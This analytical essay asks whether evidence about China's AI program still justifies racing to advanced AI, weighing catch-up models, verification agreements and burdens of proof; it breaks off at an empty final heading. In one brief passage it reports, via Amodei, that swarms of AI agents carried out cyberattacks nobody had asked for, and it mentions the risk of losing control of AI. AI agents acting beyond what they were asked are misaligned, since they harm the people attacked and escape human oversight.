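# Evidence that a rival's AI program no longer justifies racing

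## The argument for racing a rival to advanced AI

Companies in the United States and China are developing artificial intelligence systems whose abilities are growing quickly. Some of the people building these systems believe the most advanced ones could do catastrophic harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. A common reason for pressing ahead quickly anyway is that somebody else, usually China, would otherwise build them first. This is a lesser-evil argument, in which supporters accept one danger to avoid another they think is greater. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the state of the rival's program, which changes over time and is only partly visible to outsiders.

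*Racing* means developing advanced AI faster, or with less caution, than one would if no rival were developing it. A company that would have built the same system at the same speed for profit alone is not racing in this sense, even if it competes fiercely. The *rival* is the state, including its companies, whose progress people cite as the reason for racing. In most current writing, that is China. The reason *lapses* when the rival's program no longer justifies racing.

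Three technical terms recur in the evidence. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Training and running models takes many specialised chips of different makes, so analysts measure their computing power in a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip with half that peak rate counts as half a unit.

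The question is open in December 2026 because the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, and analysts disagree about how many. American policy is also unsettled. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strong enforcement of controls on chips and computing power.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

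1. Advanced AI carries a risk of catastrophe, and haste adds to the risk.
2. A rival will build it anyway.
3. The rival's getting there first would be worse than one's own side getting there first.
4. Racing lowers the chance of that, by enough to justify the added risk.

The conclusion is that one should race. The claim that a rival's victory would be worse is largely a value judgement, mixed with a forecast of how the rival would behave. The claim that the rival will build advanced AI anyway is a factual one about another country's laboratories, chips and government, and it can be true one year and false the next.

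A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gets there first if one's own side does not race, and *q* the chance if it does. Let *H* be the extra harm of a rival's victory, *r* the extra probability of catastrophe that haste brings, and *C* the harm of the catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *r* × *C*.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that racing cuts the rival's chance of winning from 40 percent to 10 percent and adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile if the rival's victory would be more than one sixth as bad as the catastrophe. Now suppose better evidence puts the rival's chance at only 4 percent, which racing would cut to 1 percent, while the added risk of catastrophe stays the same. For racing to be worthwhile, the rival's victory would now have to be more than one and two-thirds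 times as bad as the catastrophe. The argument therefore fails well before the rival's chance reaches zero, even if nobody changes their opinion of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) or of the dangers of AI.

If the rival's program no longer justifies racing, other reasons for building AI quickly may remain, such as profit or medical progress. Those reasons would then have to outweigh the risk on their own.

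### Who makes the argument

The best-known official version of the argument comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, released that November. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners described AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They asked Congress to give the executive branch funding and broad authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items needed for AI development, which would put government orders for them at the front of a supplier's queue.

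Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, explained his reasoning in an interview with Axios (2025). When the interviewer raised the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken granted that there were "definitely risks along the way" but replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case at much greater length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human, to the technological edge of the American-led coalition that won the 1991 ground war against Iraq in 100 hours. He argues that a dictator with such a lead could conquer other countries. At home, the dictator could replace soldiers and police with machines that never mutiny, removing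 the threats that have ended past dictatorships. Aschenbrenner also gives an unusual reason for racing, which is that a large lead leaves time for caution. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were safe, but a country two months ahead could not.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, reaches a milder conclusion from similar premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and swarms of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the CCP. He expects those projects to run the risks that American companies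 are trying to prevent. Even if the projects escaped disaster, he thinks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. An estimate of the rival's progress therefore matters as much to advocates of slowing down as to advocates of speed, because it determines how much they think democracies can slow.

Politicians and officials have made the argument more bluntly. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." In the same month, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that,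 under President Biden, one of the motives for restricting China's access to advanced chips was a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

### The claim that the rival will build it anyway

Advocates of racing have argued much more about how bad a Chinese victory would be than about how likely it is. The journalist Garrison Lovely read the Commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was racing towards AGI, as one commissioner had told Reuters. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published on his site Obsolete, reports that the few mentions of AGI all come in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely objects that the commissioners offered no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, though he does not claim that there wasn't one. A reader who checks the recommendation against its supporting pages will find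 this objection hard to answer. He also points out that the commissioners define AGI inconsistently, sometimes as matching people and sometimes as surpassing the best of them, which makes it unclear what China would have to achieve to win.

Aschenbrenner argues that China *could* compete because it can manufacture adequate chips, build power plants faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. For the further claim that it *will* compete, he argues only from prudence, saying that the United States should "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong if the Chinese government proves incompetent, or if it sees AI as a threat to the Party and regulates it heavily, but he "wouldn't count on it". That was a reasonable attitude while the question was open, but evidence has since settled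 it.

The argument also assumes, with the word "anyway", that nothing the United States does will change the rival's course. Many supporters of a pause reject this assumption. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who discuss pausing AI want a mutual pause, and the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would sign too. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty is "fanciful" because a government that understood the danger would also understand what it could gain by winning, and could break out of the agreement too easily. The two camps disagree mostly about whether each country could verify the other's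 compliance and respond in time to a breach.

One side's racing can also draw the other in. The essayist Gwern suggests in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* that American racing may create the race it was meant to pre-empt, since a public American success would show Beijing that AGI was possible and that it had fallen behind. Some individuals already reason this way. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. He writes that if he held up his company's work, other companies' models would still advance, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". Liu is worried about his career and about Anthropic's power, and he does not speak for the Chinese state. Still, his belief about his competitors has the same form as the American belief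 about China, and people who act on such beliefs help make them true for each other.

A project begun to beat a rival can continue after that reason no longer holds. Gwern gives the example of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders set out to beat Hitler to the bomb and kept going after it had become obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a genuine rival project.

### Objections that do not depend on the rival

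Some critics would reject racing even against a rival that is racing as hard as it can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid for dominance through AI endangers every state. If the leading state loses control of its system by rushing, everyone suffers. If it keeps control, it threatens the survival of its peers, who then have a motive to sabotage the project before it is complete, through cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. The paper opposes seeking a monopoly, but it does not favour a voluntary pause, and it wants states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, worries that an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

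Gwern's own objection is that nobody has explained what winning would achieve. A country that reached AGI a year before its rival would have a year to do something decisive. It could launch massive cyberattacks, carry out air strikes on the rival's territory, share the technology, or do nothing until the rival caught up. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the violent options, and without them the victory would be brief. Aschenbrenner's partial reply is that the leader could use its time to work on safety and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he says the United States did with nuclear technology. That would require a lasting lead, and he himself warns that China could steal the essential algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories. Elgan argues more broadly that American advances reach China by many routes, including *distillation*,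 the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and racing achieves less than its supporters suppose.

Giving up caution may also save little time. Astral Codex Ten starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Someone who accepts that figure can support a fast American program and still see no reason to cut corners on safety.

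News about China's program changes little for people who find these objections convincing, but it matters to everyone who thinks racing would be right against a rival that poses a real threat, including most of the American officials now making policy.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone judging whether the rival is still a live threat can make two mistakes. One is a *false alarm*, which means treating the rival as a live threat when it is not one. In the late 1950s, American defence officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and served to justify a large military build-up. As Lovely recounts, new intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens. A false alarm about AI would mean accepting an added risk of catastrophe to beat a rival that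 was not racing, and it might prompt that rival to start.

A *missed threat* is concluding that the threat has lapsed when it has not. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Google, which seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. An observer might have written it off, but Google had not yet concentrated its efforts, and a year and a half later it was a serious competitor. He thinks people who dismiss China make the same error, judging a rival by its present products instead of by what it could do once it tried. The comparison is loose, since Google did not have to work around export controls on chips, but the error is real. In the case of AI, it would mean that a rival built advanced AI first, possibly with less care.

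Precautions against missing a threat make needless racing more likely. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. Someone who follows that advice will seldom miss a threat, but he will also keep racing after the threat has gone, because he has decided to disregard the absence of alarming news.

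## Stating what would have to be shown

Anyone who wants to avoid both mistakes has to say what evidence would change their mind. "China is no longer a threat" is too vague for this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that losing ground to China on AI would set the country back "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Evidence about one of these harms would be weak evidence about the others. Bauschard asks which capabilities a "lead" covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. Until somebody answers, people can cite a good Chinese chatbot as proof of the threat or a shortage of Chinese chips as proof against it, and neither side has to give way.

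A testable claim names a capability and a period. The capability should be the one that makes a rival's victory frightening, such as AI that can take over AI research. The period should be the time in which getting there first would matter. The threat could then have lapsed for any of four reasons:

- The rival is stalled, meaning that it cannot reach the capability in that time.
- The rival is able to pursue the capability but has chosen not to.
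- An agreement that others can check holds the rival back.
- The rival is still advancing, but it is so far behind that the leader can slow down safely.

Any one of these would remove the reason for racing, at least for a while. They require different evidence, and some could stop being true much faster than others, so anyone who announces that the threat has lapsed should say which one they mean.

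### Stalled, holding back or under agreement

To show that a rival is stalled, one has to find something it lacks and cannot get in time. Chips are the usual candidate. The evidence would have to show that China cannot get enough of them in time, whether by making, buying, smuggling or renting them. A single Chinese model with the feared capability would refute the claim, and so would a discovery that sharply cut the computing power such a model needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives the possibility of such a discovery as a reason why control over chips may not last.

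How quickly a stall could end depends on its cause. A new chip factory takes years, but a change in American export policy could deliver chips within months, and a thief could copy a finished model even faster. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says American companies' security is still too weak to stop a foreign state from stealing their models, and Aschenbrenner also warned of this. A rival that cannot build the feared system might therefore get it soon after the leader does.

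To show that a rival is holding back by choice, an observer needs evidence that it has the means to build the feared system and is not using them. For example, its large data centres might serve customers instead of training stronger models, or its government might enforce limits on its own companies even when those limits do them real harm. Speeches about safety are weak evidence because they are easy to make. A state order to build the system would refute the claim, as would a sudden concentration of chips and researchers in one project. The government could reverse its decision in an afternoon, and the leader would then have only as long to respond as the rival took to build the system.

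Under an agreement, inspectors can supply the evidence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only at audited sites. Chip counts that matched the declarations would support the claim that the agreement was holding. Undeclared chips or a refused inspection would be strong evidence against it.

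The longer such an agreement lasts, the less time there is to respond to a breach. In Gan's illustrative model, a rival that starts six months behind and cheats on the first day of a joint pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it complies for a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7, because both countries keep adding chips while their models do not improve. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would therefore be too late if the rival cheated after a year, though not if it cheated on the first day. The AI Futures Project also worries that chips kept out of AI development during an agreement could drive a very fast burst of progress if the agreement collapsed.

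An agreement can also give both sides good reason to comply without making an attempted breach likely to fail. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Evidence that the incentives are sound therefore cannot replace evidence that the other side is complying.

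### How long a lead lasts

The claim that the rival is too far behind to matter can be expressed as the time it would need to catch up. Let *L* be the capability gap, measured as the number of months since the leader had a model as capable as the rival's current best. Let *r* be the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's past pace. If the leader stops, the rival has to make the same progress that took the leader *L* months, which takes it *L*/*r* months.

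| Gap when the leader stops | Lead lasts, if *r* = 1 | Lead lasts, if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |

The values of *r* are illustrative. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to be far enough ahead to halt for six months to check that its systems were safe. An eight-month gap would allow that at either speed, but a three-month gap would allow it only at the slower speed, with no time to spare.

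In practice the leader cannot pause for the full *L*/*r* months, because it needs time to notice that the rival is closing in, decide to restart and get its research moving again. If that takes two months, a three-month lead at *r* = 1 allows a pause of one month. The lead lasts longer if the leader slows down instead of stopping. If it continues at a fraction *s* of its past pace, and *s* is smaller than *r*, the lead lasts *L*/(*r* − *s*) months, which is 32 months when *L* = 8, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.25. If *s* is at least as large as *r*, the rival never catches up.

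These calculations treat *r* as fixed, but it can fall if the leader stops, because part of the rival's progress comes from copying and the leader would provide nothing new to copy. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. These figures imply an average *r* between one third and two thirds. Both estimates are the group's judgements, and nobody has observed such a halt.

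Gan works out how the slowdown would unfold. The rival's speed is *a* + δ*G*, where *a* is the contribution of its own research, *G* is the remaining gap in capability and δ is the share of that gap it closes each month by copying. When the leader stops, *G* shrinks, copying contributes less and less, and eventually only *a* is left. If *a* stays constant, the rival catches up after

ln(1 + *u*)/δ months,

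where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, *u* must be about 3.9, which means that copying supplies roughly 80 percent of the rival's progress at that moment. On these figures *r* starts at 1 and falls to about 0.2. The rival closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, so anyone judging by the early months would expect the lead to disappear sooner than it does. The model does not independently confirm the one-year estimate, however. Gan took the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and inferred the amount of copying from it.

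Other changes would raise *r*, possibly above 1. In the same model, a rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which gives an average *r* of about 1.4. Automated research would have a similar effect, since the rival would repeat the leader's work with better tools than the leader had. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, argues that distillation and evasion of export controls have allowed Chinese projects to stay close behind, and thinks that acting against both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Even at *r* = 1, a lead of that size would permit a pause of a year or more.

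Whether a given lead is long enough also depends on how much time safety work needs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) treats the rival's catch-up time as a limit on how late the leader may reach any level of capability, since the rival could overtake it at any of them. In the paper's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and may take up to 30 with a 12-month allowance. Keeping the monthly risk of catastrophe under roughly 1 percent requires at least 17.2 months of safety research, even with every chip devoted to it. If safety research proved less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the deadline and the risk limit. Nobody has measured that productivity, and intelligence about China would not reveal it.

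A convincing case that the leader can slow down safely needs a measurement of the gap, an estimate of *r* for a world in which the leader *has* slowed, and a plan that fits comfortably into the resulting time. The case would weaken gradually if successive Chinese models narrowed the gap, and it could fail suddenly if the leader's best model were stolen. Barnett and Scher conclude that if the lead is too short, the United States could not pause alone and would have to include China from the start.

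### Would the rival race if the leader slowed?

In the inequality for deciding whether to race, *p* is the chance that the rival gets there first if one's own side does not race. But almost all the evidence about China's program comes from a period in which American companies have been advancing as fast as they can. That evidence bears on whether China is racing now, which people often confuse with whether China would race if the United States slowed down.

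Knowing whether China is racing does not settle whether the United States should keep racing, because China's response to an American stop would depend on its motives. If China is racing because it fears American dominance, it might ease off once that danger receded. If it wants the technology for growth or military power, it would probably continue, and might try harder now that it had a better chance of winning. If it is staying out because it thinks advanced AI is too dangerous, it would have no obvious reason to change its mind when the Americans stopped. But if it is staying out because it cannot win, or because copying is cheaper, it might well join in.

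Many people take it for granted that China would develop AGI even if Western organisations gave up. When DMMF, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why, one reply agreed that this was not at all obvious, since Chinese leaders already seemed worried about global catastrophes. Their apparent worry is a reason for doubt but not much more, because a government can fear a catastrophe and still race towards it, as the American argument for racing recommends.

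Beijing's reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown shows how it received a proposal to slow down while preserving the American lead, but not what it would do if the United States slowed on other terms. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the response was hostile. But the essay had also urged Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. The Chinese government had reason to object to those demands whatever it thought of slowing down. An American slowdown was also not on offer. President Trump came out against one the day after the essay appeared, according to the Chinese news report *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (观察者网, 2026).

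A limited slowdown would be a better test. Barnett and Scher think the United States would give up enough by halting to show that it took the danger seriously, which might make an international agreement more likely. They also share Gwern's worry that an American crash program could draw China into the race. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might follow an American slowdown because it too wants AI to develop safely, and that if it did not, the United States could speed up again. The result would be easy to misread, though, because a rival that had made no new effort would still gain ground quickly at first by copying what the leader had already done. A narrowing gap would therefore not be enough to prove a race, and observers would also have to look for added effort, such as new chip orders or researchers moved from other work.

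### Writing the tests down first

People can easily fit news about a secretive rival to what they already believe. Someone who is sure that China is racing can treat a strong Chinese model as proof and a weak one as a sign that the best work is hidden. Analysts can guard against this by writing down, before the evidence arrives, which findings would count for or against the claim.

IFP proposes something similar for "pacing", a word it considers too vague to guide policy. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, with incentives to move resources elsewhere if a threshold is crossed. IFP points out that some disagreements about slowing down are disagreements about what will happen. People who make opposite predictions can therefore accept the same threshold, because each expects to be proved right. An American hawk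 and a sceptic could likewise agree that a six-month pause would be acceptable if the gap on a named set of tests was at least eight months, and unacceptable if it was under four. They would also have to agree on what to do in between. Settling those numbers before the result is known makes it harder for either of them to choose a threshold that gives the answer they want.

States do hide weapons programs, so "they might be hiding it" is a fair reason to look harder. As an answer to every reassuring finding, however, it makes the justification for racing permanent, because even a failure to find a secret project is taken as a sign of how well China has hidden it. If finding a secret data centre would raise one's estimate of the threat, then a search that could have found one and did not must lower it, if only slightly. Anyone who suspects a hidden project can make the suspicion testable by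 saying how large it would be, how many chips and how much electricity it would need, and what traces should appear by what date.

People who dismiss the threat can protect their view in the same way. Someone convinced that China can only copy may attribute every impressive Chinese model to distillation. They should say in advance what a Chinese laboratory would have to achieve to change their mind.

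Fixed tests have drawbacks. A rival that knows the thresholds can aim to stay just under them, for example by keeping its best model out of public testing, so a government might file the exact figures with a legislative committee instead of publishing them. A test can also stop being useful, as a benchmark does once every good model passes it. Its users should then replace it and record their reasons before they see the next results.

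## Who must prove the case, and how strongly

With tests agreed in advance, it is still unclear what to do when the results are mixed, as they often will be with a secretive state. Courts use two rules to decide a case when the trial leaves the answer in doubt. The *burden of proof* is the duty to make the case, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden.

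The burden of proof could fall on those who want to race, those who say the threat has lapsed, or the rival. Some lawyers and philosophers would assign it to no one and compare the expected harms instead. If the evidence about China is inconclusive, the United States slows down when advocates of racing bear the burden and keeps racing when their opponents do.

### The people who want to race

Racing exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts by presuming that nobody may expose others to risk. He allows exceptions only where the exposure is part of an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Road traffic can pass this test because the people cars endanger also benefit from transport. Racing is harder to justify this way. A farmer in Peru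 would be fully exposed to an AI catastrophe but has no vote in Washington, and someone would have to explain what he gains if the Americans finish first.

International law places a similar burden on states that use force. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and claimed self-defence because a missile had hit one ship and a mine had damaged another. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible. The judges called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the claim of self-defence. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer, argues in *Evidence of Terror* (2002) that a state should have clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence.

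Racing endangers bystanders to prevent a threat from someone else, though it is not an armed attack. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that defenders must compare a harmful option with less harmful ones, and that the extra protection has to justify the extra harm. Racers would therefore have to show both that the threat is live and that racing adds enough protection to justify its added danger, compared with guarding U.S. models against theft and enforcing U.S. chip controls. Neither of those measures requires haste.

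The trouble with this position is that slowing down also puts people at risk. If China is a real threat, the people it might come to dominate have not consented to that risk either. One reply is that a government is more responsible for dangers it creates than for dangers it fails to prevent. This reply is convincing for private citizens but less so for a government, because protecting its people from foreign states is a large part of its job. The reply is stronger for people in other countries, whom the American government endangers but has no mandate to protect.

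Some developers already accept a similar burden of proof for the safety of their own systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for these documents to amount to "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use. A developer that could not make such a case would need a very good argument about China to justify continuing.

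### The people who say the threat has lapsed

The case for putting the burden here is that missing a threat could do permanent harm, while a false alarm can end as soon as better evidence arrives. Kuiken and Aschenbrenner both reason this way when they advise the United States to assume a serious Chinese effort. The Bush administration's *National Security Strategy* of 2002 applied the same reasoning to terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction. It held that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain.

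The most extreme version is the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind attributes to Vice President Dick Cheney in a 2006 book of that name. In November 2001, officials briefed Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney said if there was a one percent chance such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". A one percent chance of nuclear terrorism deserves a major response, but someone who treats it as a certainty will respond the same way at 1 percent as at 99 and accept the same side effects.

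Cheney's reasoning resembles the precautionary principle of environmental law. The *Rio Declaration* (1992) contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The *Wingspread Statement* (1998), written by scientists, lawyers and activists, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

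The precautionary principle can support both sides of the debate about racing. A government that fears an AI catastrophe can use it to justify slowing down until someone proves that haste is safe, and a government that fears Chinese domination can use it to justify hurrying until someone proves that China has dropped out. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the principle forbid every course of action, because inaction and regulation carry risks of their own. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually noticed only one of the dangers.

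Philosophers have tried to repair the precautionary principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under three conditions taken from John Rawls. They must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the other options must carry outcomes they could not accept. The race does not meet these conditions, because no option secures an acceptable minimum. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), adds that the principle must be consistent, so it may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. If a one percent chance of disaster is enough to rule out an option, it rules out both racing and slowing down. Choosing between them would require demanding stronger evidence of harm until only one was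 ruled out, which amounts to comparing probabilities.

Missing a real threat from a rival is serious because the harm can't be undone, but an AI catastrophe couldn't be undone either. The argument for caution about the rival was stronger during the missile gap, when a false alarm mainly cost money.

The rival can also adopt the same rule. In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban argues against a general licence for preventive war partly because every state could use it, and rivals would then see each other's preparations as grounds to attack. If American officials may presume from thin evidence that China is racing, Chinese officials may presume the same of the United States, and they have much better evidence, since American companies are ahead and announce their plans.

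### The rival

China could settle many factual questions by opening its data centres. Jeremy Bentham argued in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827) that the burden should fall on whichever party can discharge it with the least delay, trouble and expense. The US Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. United States* (1961) that fairness does not ordinarily require a litigant to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The UN Security Council put that burden on Iraq when it ordered the country to account for its weapons. On this view, if China refuses to show what it is building, others may assume the worst.

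In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain sued Albania after mines damaged two of its warships in Albanian waters. Britain could not investigate there freely, and Albania denied knowing about the mines. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania, but did allow Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, which helped Britain win. The same approach would suit a secretive AI program. Observers who could not inspect its sites could draw conclusions from chip purchases and electricity use, even if they would consider such conclusions too indirect when inspection was possible. They would still need some evidence to support those conclusions.

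A rival's silence about its AI program is poor evidence that the program still justifies racing, because a state can have other reasons to stay silent. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to expose cheating can also expose weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. If China's program had stalled, China might be especially reluctant to reveal how far behind it was.

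The comparison with a lawsuit also fails for a more basic reason. A litigant who does not meet the burden of proof loses only his own case, but if China stays silent and the United States therefore races, any resulting catastrophe falls on everybody, including people who had no power to open a Chinese data centre to inspection. China's refusal to cooperate can make a threat more likely, but it does not entitle the United States to impose a risk on other countries, such as Peru.

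### Nobody

The remaining option is to set no burden of proof and act on expected harm, the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. The American judge Learned Hand applied this idea in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. He held that an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) applies cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, pandemics and other extreme dangers.

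This method does not always favour restraint. John Yoo, a former Bush Justice Department lawyer, argues in *Using Force* (2004) that states should weigh the probability and magnitude of an attack instead of waiting until it is imminent. This standard would permit some wars that the traditional law of self-defence forbids.

An expected-harm standard has the advantage of counting both dangers. It can also account for part of what is right in the other positions by giving extra weight to harms that are irreversible or that people have not consented to. But it needs probabilities, and the people who supply them may want a particular answer. An official who has already decided to race can usually find a respectable estimate that supports racing.

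Rules about proof also affect what people do before anyone applies them, as the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow emphasises in *Burden of Proof* (2012). If Washington stopped racing at the first sign of Chinese weakness, Beijing would have a reason to fake weakness. If Washington would race regardless of the evidence, Beijing would gain nothing by holding back. An estimate of the harms in a single year leaves out both effects.

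### How probable must the threat be?

Even so, expected harm gives the clearest account of what the argument for racing requires. Suppose racing adds a probability *c* of catastrophe, whether or not the rival is a live threat. If the threat is real, racing also removes a probability *b* of a comparable harm, namely the rival's victory. Let *P* be the probability that the threat is real. Racing then prevents harm with probability *P* × *b* and causes it with probability *c*, so it is worthwhile only if

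*P* × *b* > *c*, or *P* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 2 percent and *b* is 10 percent. The threshold is then 20 percent. For someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be twice as bad as a Chinese victory, *c* counts twice, which raises the threshold to 40 percent. The formula is the earlier inequality for deciding whether to race, but it separates the chance that the threat is live from how much racing would help if it is.

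Racing can therefore be right even when the threat is probably not real. If the threshold is 20 percent, a government should race against a rival that has a 30 percent chance of being a live threat, even though the race will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. But if *c* is larger than *b*, the threshold is above 100 percent, and racing is wrong even against a rival that is certainly racing.

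The formula also shows when Cheney's rule would be correct. A threshold of 1 percent requires *b* to be 100 times *c*. If racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, *b* would have to be 200 percent, which is impossible. A supporter of the rule would have to argue either that racing added much less risk, or that a Chinese victory was at least twice as bad as the catastrophe and racing was sure to prevent it.

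Nobody will know *P* exactly. The evidence will leave a range of plausible values, and the burden of proof determines the decision only when that range spans the threshold.

| Range for *P* on the evidence | Threshold 20% | Threshold 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | Do not race | Do not race |
| 10–35% | Burden decides | Do not race |
| 30–60% | Race | Burden decides |
| 50–80% | Race | Race |

People who disagree about the burden of proof can still agree about what to do if the evidence is good enough. They may also disagree about the values of *c* and *b*. If *c* could be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent and *b* anywhere from 5 to 10 percent, the threshold is between 10 and 80 percent. Learning more about Chinese data centres would not narrow the range for *c*, which depends on how dangerous American haste is. A government could therefore know a great deal about its rival and still have to rely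 on the burden of proof because it knew too little about its own companies' safety.

In those unresolved cases, the people who want to race have the weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt, because they are asking others to carry a risk. Bentham's point about access also counts against them when they are in government, since officials can read classified intelligence and order more of it, and an outsider who doubts the threat can do neither. The argument from irreversibility does not favor them, because it applies to both harms. However, this rule covers only cases that the evidence leaves open, and it does not justify ignoring a probability clearly above the threshold.

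### Legal standards and reversible decisions

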